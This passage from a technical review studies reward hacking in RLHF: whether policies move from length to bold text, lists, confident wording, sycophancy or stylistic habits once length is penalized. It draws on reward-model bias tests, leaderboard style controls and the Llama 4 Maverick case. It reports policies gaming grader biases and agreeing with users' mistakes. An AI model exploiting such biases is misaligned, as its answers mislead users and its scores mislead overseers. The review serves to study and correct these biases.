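| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty in GRPO | Yes, four seeds | Stated confidence, sycophancy, two accuracy tests | Strong penalty raised confidence by 4 points and cut TriviaQA accuracy by 15; sycophancy showed no clear change |
| Lamparth and colleagues, two length corrections with best-of-N | Yes, same reward models uncorrected | None | Fitted curve often reversed the length preference within prompts; small changes in quality |
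| Baldo and colleagues, penalties written during training | Yes, one run per task | All the habits on the penalty list | Habits were more common without the penalties; benchmark scores rose with them |
| Baldo and colleagues, retrained reward model | Yes, but not scored on the new habits | Habits found in a new run | Most old habits returned; overly short replies were new |
| *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, length penalty in PPO | None for caution | Caution, through examples only | Over-cautious answers remained |
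| Beigi and colleagues, Auditor trained on length | Yes, ordinary PPO | Sycophancy, code gaming | Both fell along with length |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, ensemble of reward models | Yes, single reward models | Lists | About half of answers had lists with the ensemble and with most single models |
| Wang and colleagues, planted bonus and no control | Yes, training without the bonus | Only the planted pattern | Hard-to-produce patterns spread slowly; patterns common in good answers began early |

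## Direct tests of what reward models prefer

Researchers can test a reward model without training a policy. They take pairs of answers that differ in one property, such as bold text, and measure how often the answer with that property gets the higher score. If the property makes an answer neither better nor worse, a win rate far from 50% means a policy could exploit the reward model by adding or dropping the property. These tests take far less compute than the training runs in the previous section.

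Direct tests can't show which of those exploits a policy will use. A win rate measures how often one answer scores higher, while training responds to the size of the gap between scores. The optimal policy also makes much more use of a feature that the starting model already produces often, as the earlier example of a common and a rare feature showed.

Average scores can even point in the wrong direction, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In an invented example, half of the starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, for an average of 0.5, so the reward model seems to discourage agreement. Under a strong KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 10, the optimal policy does agree slightly less, in 49% of answers. Under a weaker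 one, with β = 1, it agrees in 85%, because the rare high-scoring answers now dominate. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this coefficient, so their β rises as the penalty weakens.)

### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers with a given formatting pattern from seven chat models, then removed the pattern to make pairs that were otherwise identical. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and counted ties as half a win. With that many pairs, an unbiased model could give the patterned version a win rate anywhere from about 43% to 57% by chance. The table shows the patterned version's win rate, in percent, for six of the models they tested.

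| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic, a judge model | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after further training) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |
| Zephyr, a DPO policy scored by its implied reward | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 |

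All of these except Zephyr strongly preferred bold text. Removing a few asterisks barely shortens an answer, so length bias can't explain that preference. Human voters also prefer formatted answers, though less strongly than GPT-4 does.

Very little data can make a reward model prefer formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed formatted answers, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version.

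| Pairs added | Win rate for bold, bold pairs added | Win rate for lists, list pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding about 100 pairs made a reward model that had been indifferent to lists clearly prefer them. The filtered data contained no examples in which a formatted answer lost, so nothing counteracted the added pairs. With ordinary data, where formatted answers both win and lose, shifting the model's preference would probably take more pairs.

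The policies then exploited the bias. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-N with a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. As N grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. DPO also increased both patterns. Online DPO, which samples fresh answers from the updated policy in each of three rounds, increased them much more than ordinary DPO did on the same number of prompts. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. PPO also ended with more formatting than ordinary DPO.

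The researchers describe no length control in these runs, so formatting can grow without one. This favours the view that formatting and length exploits coexist over the view that one replaces the other. A length control might still have increased formatting further, but the researchers didn't compare runs with and without one.

Testing on fixed pairs also has limits. The reward model trained only on the filtered data preferred lists in just 51% of the test pairs, yet DPO against it still made lists more common. Lists may occur alongside something else that this reward model scores highly, such as detail, in which case the policy would write more lists without any direct reward for them.

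### Recent reward models that penalize padding

The length controls in earlier sections mostly start from a reward model that favours long answers, but some newer reward models have the opposite bias on at least one test. *One Bias After Another*, which introduced the "length direction" correction described earlier, examined five public reward models. One is an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, and the developers of the other four curated their training data to remove the preference for wordy answers.

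The researchers collected a wrong answer and a correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They had Llama 3.1 8B pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. If a reward model scores only correctness, padding shouldn't affect how often it scores the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Padded, after removing the length direction |
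|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa's accuracy was about chance when the correct answer was concise and rose when that answer was padded. The same padding made all four newer models less accurate. The Allen model preferred the wrong answer on 19% of problems when the correct one was concise and on 44% when it was padded. The researchers conclude that efforts to remove length bias can reverse it, so that a reward model prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

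Part of the penalty may be fair, because a small language model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced mistakes or clumsy repetition. Removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, which suggests that wordiness caused most of the loss. However, that direction came from comparing padded answers with concise ones, so it may also capture other signs of a padded rewrite.

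The reversal also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but the longer answers there may be better. In the best-of-N tests in the previous section, three of the four also slightly favoured longer answers to the same general request. These models seem to penalize extra words that add nothing but still reward longer answers that add content.

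Adding a length penalty to a reward model that already penalizes padding could easily bias it toward short answers, because the fixed penalty applies to every token, including useful ones. In the GRPO runs, clear damage appeared only once the penalty had made answers shorter than the starting model's.

### Hedging and confident wording

If exploits moved from length to confident wording, reward models should score hedged answers lower than direct ones. Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that they tend to. *One Bias After Another* tested this by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

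The table shows how much accuracy each reward model lost, on average across four question sets, when only the correct answer was hedged. The last two columns show how often a hedged wrong answer beat a direct wrong answer on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Loss after removing the hedging direction | Hedged wrong answer wins | Wins after removing the direction |
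|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |

All five reward models penalize hedging, sometimes enough to score a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork Llama scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

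The newer reward models, whose developers worked to remove length bias, lose two to three times as much accuracy to hedging as the older DeBERTa. This could mean the exploit migrated from length to hedging, but DeBERTa picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedging, so it had less accuracy to lose. The models also differ in size, base model and training data.

DeBERTa's results are also evidence that the penalty on hedging doesn't come from length controls. It strongly favoured padded answers in the mathematics test, yet it preferred direct answers to hedged ones, even though hedging makes an answer longer. On mathematics questions that it otherwise got right, it preferred the direct version 78.6% of the time. At least one reward model without a length correction therefore penalized hedging, so the exploit was probably available before the controls.

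A length control could still make the penalty for hedging larger, because hedges add words. The strongest length penalty in the GRPO experiment, 8 points per 100 tokens, takes more than half a point off an answer with seven extra words. To measure this effect, researchers could compare the scores of each hedged answer and a version with seven neutral words in place of the hedge, before and after a length correction. If only the hedged version scores lower than the plain answer, the reward model penalizes the expression of doubt itself. If both do, part of the penalty is for length.

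Removing the hedging direction cancelled the penalty on hedging and also made Skywork Llama's preference for direct answers depend on whether it got the question right. Before the correction, it preferred the direct version of a correct MMLU answer to the hedged version over 98% of the time, whether or not it would have picked the correct answer without hedging. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version on 65.4% of the questions it got right and 33.7% of those it got wrong. Its scores apparently contained some information about its own reliability, which the penalty had hidden.

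Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers adapted a test from Leng and colleagues and attached the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer. They then measured the rank correlation between the label each reward model preferred on correct answers and whether the model could pick out the right answer. It was 0.35 for Skywork Llama, 0.27 for the Allen model and 0.18 for Skywork Qwen 8B. Fully removing the confidence directions raised it to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it to 0.13 for Skywork Llama and 0.10 for the Allen model. Removing half kept it at 0.35 for Skywork Llama and raised it to 0.33 for the other two. Full removal therefore overcorrects in models whose preferred confidence is informative.

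These tests found that reward models favour confident wording, which makes the rise in stated confidence in the penalized GRPO runs more plausible. They don't show that a length control increases that preference, because they didn't compare how the same reward model scores hedging with and without a length correction.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy was a known problem in preference data before the newer reward models appeared. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward agreement itself.

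*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for sycophancy. The researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggested an answer and checked whether the model switched. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the switch rate ranged from 24% (Skywork Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa). The Allen model switched 58% of the time, nearly as often as the older DeBERTa. The three Skywork models were less sycophantic than DeBERTa but penalize hedging more, so exploits don't all grow or shrink together from one generation of reward models to the next.

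Removing a single direction didn't fix this bias. On one set of questions, it reduced Skywork Qwen 8B's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions where the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it also reduced the model's rate of accepting the correction, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, it increased the Allen model's rate of switching to wrong answers from 75.6% to 88.7%.

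This seems to be because the reward models represent helpful and harmful agreement in much the same way. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell the two apart. Given one example of each, it ordered them correctly 49% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of classifier was right 81% to 100% of the time for length and hedging.

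Shapira and colleagues measured the score gap more directly, using factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in half and correct it in the other half, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

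On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, corrections scored higher on average. A single average over all prompts would therefore hide the cases where the reward favours agreement. The researchers split the prompts by which kind of reply scored higher and ran best-of-N on each group. As N increased, sycophancy rose where agreement scored higher and fell where correction did. They classified the prompts using replies from a different model than the one they sampled in best-of-N. This is good evidence that fixed tests can sometimes predict which way a policy will move. This case is easier to predict than most, because best-of-N selects replies directly by the same reward model's scores and stays close to the starting model.

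The theory also explains why a reward model might not favour agreement even when raters usually do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average score gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is especially good. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average.

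Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters who write their own prompts make the bias worse. A person who holds a mistaken belief may put it in the question and then prefer the answer that repeats it. Raters who didn't write the prompt would be less likely to share the mistake. The paper doesn't test this.

Controlling for length could make the reward models prefer agreement on more prompts. In the Reddit data described earlier, answers that endorsed the user were shorter than the rest. If the same is true here, the reward for length has been raising the scores of corrections relative to agreement. Researchers could check this without training anything, by subtracting a length correction from the scores and recounting the prompts where agreement scores higher.

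Their proposed remedy for sycophancy is a penalty on agreement with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's rate. In the invented example at the start of this section, where the optimal policy agreed 85% of the time at β = 1, a penalty of about 1.76 would bring the share back to 50%. They prove that, of all policies that avoid the increase in agreement, the one this penalty produces is closest to the uncorrected RLHF policy. But the penalty also raises the relative weight of every correcting reply, and with it any habit those replies tend to share, such as length. They have not yet tested the remedy in training.

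### Answer order and familiar style

When *One Bias After Another* moved the correct choice between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions, every reward model's accuracy varied with that position. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last. Removing the directions that encode position cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions on mathematics questions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork Llama's stayed at about 7.7. A policy could exploit this bias by choosing the first option whenever it is unsure, and counting words or headings would not reveal it.

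The paper also tested whether reward models prefer particular models' writing styles. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, then correlated this figure with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork Llama also gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2.

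This is weaker evidence of a bias than the other tests provide, because the answers differed in content as well as style. Text typical of Qwen2.5 7B may simply be better than text typical of Llama 2. If the preference is real, though, it matters for migration, because a policy could gain reward by adopting many small habits at once. Anyone counting lists, hedges and flattery would see little change in any of them. The researchers found no single direction that captured this style, and they expect a simple global correction to fail.

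### Does correcting one preference change another?

Migration could begin in the reward model if correcting one bias strengthened another. OffsetBias comes closest to showing this. Its developers trained FsfairX further on comparisons designed to counter several known biases. Afterward, the model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, while its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining formatting bias to the new data not addressing formatting. The biases OffsetBias's developers described include length, so a length correction may have increased the reward for lists. But the training changed many things at once, and the size of the change could depend on the particular comparisons used.

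Correcting only the score gives the opposite result. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared a fixed length penalty, the fitted curve and the paper's own method, CIRM, on two reward models. One of the tests, RM-Bench, includes pairs in which the correct answer is more elaborately styled than the wrong one and pairs in which it is plainer.

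| Reward model and correction | Accuracy, correct answer has more style | Accuracy, correct answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88% | 50% |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 82% | 60% |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 60% | 80% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89% | 49% |
| GRM, none | 87% | 46% |
| GRM, fixed length penalty | 84% | 51% |
| GRM, fitted curve | 70% | 67% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86% | 48% |

Both length corrections weakened the preference for styled answers, and the fitted-curve correction reversed it in FsfairX. This is mathematically expected if styled answers are usually longer. At least for these reward models, the results count against the idea that the exploit moved from length to formatting.

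CIRM is designed to remove five biases together: length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each one, Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons in the reward model whose activity most closely follows that feature. When the model scores an answer, they replace the activity of those neurons with its typical value, so long and short answers produce the same signal there. The method alters less than 2% of the model's neurons.

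The correction avoided the trade-offs of the length penalty mostly because it changed little. On RewardBench, FsfairX's overall accuracy rose from 86.68% to 86.80%. Its accuracy on pairs in which the correct answer had fewer paragraphs fell from 75.6% to 74.9%, although paragraph count was one of the correction's five targets. GRM showed a similar drop. The researchers suspect that the corrections for different biases interfere with one another, but a change this small could also be noise.

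They then used the corrected scores to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. CIRM changed the average length of the policy's answers by 1% or less, while the fixed penalty cut it by 21% with FsfairX and 28% with GRM. CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate, but the penalty raised it more. Because CIRM removed so little length, we can't learn much from it about what replaces length. We also can't tell from the reported scores whether the policies used more bold text or exclamation marks.

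Zhang and colleagues had more success with *ODIN*'s two-head design, replacing the length count with a count of bold words or list items. Their ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. Correcting for both reduced these figures to 50.5% and 53%, and accuracy on other test pairs barely changed. Many training batches contain no bold text, which makes the correlation in the loss unstable, so they grouped the formatted pairs together and skipped that part of the loss for the other batches. Deleting formatted answers instead would have removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by several points.

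They also corrected each pattern on its own, but did not report how correcting for bold affected the preference for lists, or how correcting for lists affected the preference for bold. *One Bias After Another* likewise reports each correction's effect only on the bias it targets. Researchers could fill this gap with little work by applying each correction in turn and running every test after each one. This would show, before anyone trains a policy, whether correcting one preference strengthens another.

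### Why the preferences differ in sign

Reward models favour different style features, partly because of their training data. In the comparisons that trained FsfairX, bold text and lists were more common in preferred answers, while emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected ones. FsfairX favours the first two and penalizes the others. Zhang and colleagues report that Zephyr's preferences also match its training data, but their figures don't support this. Exclamation marks appear in 22.5% of the preferred answers in its data and 24.0% of the rejected ones, yet Zephyr favours them 72% of the time. Lists were clearly more common in preferred answers, but Zephyr is indifferent to them. Zephyr's score is the change in an answer's probability during DPO, which may reflect the policy's own tendencies as well as the raters' choices.

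A reward model's preferences also depend on what raters judge. ArmoRM scores answers on several aspects of content and shows no clear preference for lists or emojis, though it still strongly favours bold text. Models differ even when they share the same data and training procedure. The three Skywork models, which differ in their base model, follow a user's wrong suggestion at rates from 24% to 43%.

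Because of these differences, policies trained with different reward models are unlikely to all shift to the same exploit after a length control. Training with FsfairX would reward a policy for adding bold text and avoiding emojis, while training on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts would reward it for adding both. Whether or not a study finds migration with one reward model, its result may therefore not carry over to another.

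## Leaderboard scores adjusted for length and style

Leaderboard judges, like reward models, tend to favour long answers. AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors vote, therefore both publish scores adjusted for length. Arena also adjusts for formatting. A model that ranks lower after such an adjustment has probably benefited from its length or style. Leaderboards compare finished models rather than train them, so these adjustments can affect later models only if developers respond to them.

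### The win rate at equal length

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers originally left length uncontrolled because the judge's preference for long answers was similar to that of human raters. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference much further than they probably could have exploited that of human raters.

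In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length gap / standard deviation of the gap) + instruction term.

The model term measures general strength against the baseline. The length gap is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, and φ measures how much the judge's verdict on this model depends on that gap. The tanh function flattens large gaps, so an answer three standard deviations longer gets little more credit than one two standard deviations longer. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The adjusted score is the average predicted result across all instructions with the length term set to zero.

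The table works through two leaderboard models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a Mistral model from the company Snorkel. The Snorkel model was built with DPO and the PairRM reward model, and it returns the best of 16 answers. The lengths and win rates at the top and bottom are real. The values in between are invented to roughly match them, and they leave out the instruction term.

| | GPT-4, June 2023 | Snorkel's Mistral |
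|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters (baseline: 2,049) | 1,140 | 2,616 |
| Published raw win rate | 15.8% | 34.9% |
| Model term | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| φ | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Length feature, for a gap of one standard deviation | −0.76 | +0.76 |
| Log-odds with the length term | −1.56 | −0.62 |
| Predicted win rate | 17% | 35% |
| Log-odds without the length term | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Predicted win rate at equal length | 31% | 30% |
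| Published length-controlled win rate | 30.2% | 30.0% |

A 19-point lead for the Mistral model disappears. GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard and the Mistral model fell eight.

Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, tended to rise on the leaderboard after the adjustment. The biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The ranking doesn't show whether any such exploitation came from training or from developers picking versions that scored well.

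Adjusting the scores also raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. The increase suggests that the judge overvalued length more than the voters did. It doesn't show that the adjusted score measures quality independently of length, because Arena's raw scores also favour long answers.

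Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the request, while its adjusted win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjusted win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%.

### Where the adjustment falls short

A developer can still raise the adjusted score by choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to follow word limits and then varied only the limit in the prompt. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The top of that range is about the score of Mistral Medium, a stronger model, and the bottom is about that of the original Llama 3 8B.

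Some of this movement may be legitimate, because a very short answer has less room for useful content. The researchers argue that the right length is undefined for many requests, and they propose putting a limit in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as an automatic loss. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts. The automatic loss prevents a model from winning by exceeding the limit, but the judge isn't given the limit when it compares the remaining answers. A longer answer within the limit could still have an advantage.

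The regression also needs each model to write some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. One model in that paper wrote an average of 1,883 more characters per answer than Llama 3 8B Instruct. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the equal-length win rate is an extrapolation to answers the model rarely writes.

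Length adjustment can also overrate a model whose answers are deliberately truncated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without a penalty on φ, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A weak penalty on φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A model that refuses briefly when it can't answer could unintentionally get a smaller boost of the same kind.

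The length-controlled win rate is still in use. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) states that it "removes the length bias", a stronger claim than these results support. Controlling for length also doesn't correct other faults in the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

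### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators began adjusting for style after some of its rankings puzzled users. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked near the top, and Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, and partly to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

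The operators, then called LMSYS, explained the new method in a post in August 2024, *Does style matter?* Arena already estimated each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS added four style terms:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + the sum of (style coefficient × style difference).

The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature, the difference between two answers with values A and B is (A − B) / (A + B), which is then normalized. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token gap count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

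In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A Gemini model classified the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The table gives the coefficients from both posts.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, 2024 | 0.267 | | | |
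| Formatting only, 2024 | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

By the formula, one unit of the length feature gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match, and one unit of the list feature gives about 51%. Formatting seems to matter much more when length is left out of the regression, because long answers tend to have more formatting. Adding length reduces the coefficient on lists by almost three quarters, while adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient on length.

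The coefficient on emojis was −0.004, so voters didn't reward emojis in themselves. Tone mattered a little more, with coefficients from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that comparison doesn't adjust for length, and they may also have been longer.

By these numbers, a developer who switched from length to formatting would gain much less on Arena than from length. The gain could be larger on AlpacaEval, because GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text and lists in the previous section's paired tests, and the length-controlled score doesn't adjust for either.

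The next table shows how some models' overall Arena ranks changed in 2024. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

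LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same, and on the harder prompts it moved only from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient. A control's effect on a model's rank depends on both how much voters care about the feature and how far the model's answers differ from its rivals' on it, so Claude 3 Opus evidently used much less formatting than its competitors.

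### What the votes can't separate

Both adjustments can remove real quality along with the credit for length, as can subtracting Huang and colleagues' fitted curve from rewards. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the model affects length, which in turn affects the verdict. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead counts part of length's effect as real quality. It splits quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does.

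Arena's regression includes a strength term for every model, so its length coefficient comes mostly from variation within pairings, such as how often a model wins when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. Length can still be confounded with quality, because a model may write more on the questions it understands best. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. It calls its analysis observational and says it hopes to run randomized trials.

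*JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests that length can strongly affect human preferences. The experiment used generated answers of deliberately different quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged. When new answers were generated with the lengths reversed, the better answer's win rate with human judges fell from 70.3% to 43.7% in matched comparisons.

Suppose the better answer's lead over 50% is the sum of a part Q that doesn't depend on length and a part L that does, and that reversing the lengths only changes the sign of L. Then Q + L = 20.3 points and Q − L = −6.3 points, so Q = 7.0 and L = 13.3. At equal length, the better answer would win 57% of the time, and length would account for about two thirds of its original lead.

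The researchers caution that this calculation doesn't separate length bias from quality. Changing an answer's length usually changes its content too, as with the counterfactual training pairs described earlier, so L probably includes some real quality.

Medical questions show the opposite risk, that voters reward length even when it doesn't bring the expected quality. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers people preferred for clinical cases were systematically longer, and models with higher preference scores tended to do worse on the ratings that matter most for safety. A length adjustment might improve such a ranking, but it would not correct any other mistakes voters make about safety.

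A single coefficient per feature also averages preferences across people and questions. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed Arena votes and found that preferences vary with the prompt, mainly for stylistic features such as verbosity, tone and formatting. If some users want a list and others want a paragraph, the average can be near zero even though both groups have strong preferences. Neither group can then use the adjusted ranking to find the model it would prefer.

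### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high rank on the Arena leaderboard. The ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles and said it would add the public version to the leaderboard and update its policies.

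A Meta spokesperson similarly described the model to TechCrunch as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena", according to AI News. heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta had also labelled the model as optimized for conversation.

In the released battles, the customized experimental version of Llama 4 consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emojis, and list it among the models that fell. The public version ranked 32nd on April 12, although The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often small.

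Adjusting for style therefore removes only a small part of the gap between the two versions, at least as measured by rank. Voters may have liked qualities of the experimental version that the four counts don't measure, such as warmth or humour. The experimental version may also have been better at some tasks. Comparing both versions' answers to the same prompts, with and without their formatting, would help separate these explanations.

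The episode is good evidence that a developer shaped a model to win votes, but weak evidence that exploits move from length to style, because the answers were longer as well as more formatted and more emotional. The raw leaderboard still rewarded length, and the model appears to have used every feature that correlated with votes at once. This matches the mathematical prediction for a KL-penalized policy trained without a length control, although nobody outside Meta can say how much of the style came from training.

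### Developers as a second optimizer

Adjusting a leaderboard score doesn't change the reward in anyone's training run. Even if Dubois and colleagues' regression removes credit for length, a policy trained against a reward model that favors long answers will keep producing them. A shift from length to formatting would have to come from developers choosing the comparison data, reward model, settings and release version to raise their leaderboard scores.

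Suppose a developer is choosing between two finished versions of a model. Version A writes long answers and has a raw win rate of 40%, or 30% at equal length. Version B writes shorter, heavily formatted answers and has a raw win rate of 36%, or 34% at equal length. The developer would release A based on the raw score and B based on the adjusted score. Choosing B gives users more heavily formatted answers, although neither version changed. The exploit migrates from length to formatting through the choice of release, so measurements of a single training run would miss it.

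In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Arena battles and found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

Arena replied that this kind of testing has little effect on scores. By its estimate, the gain is about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the votes. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. With 3,000 votes, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above its true strength on average.

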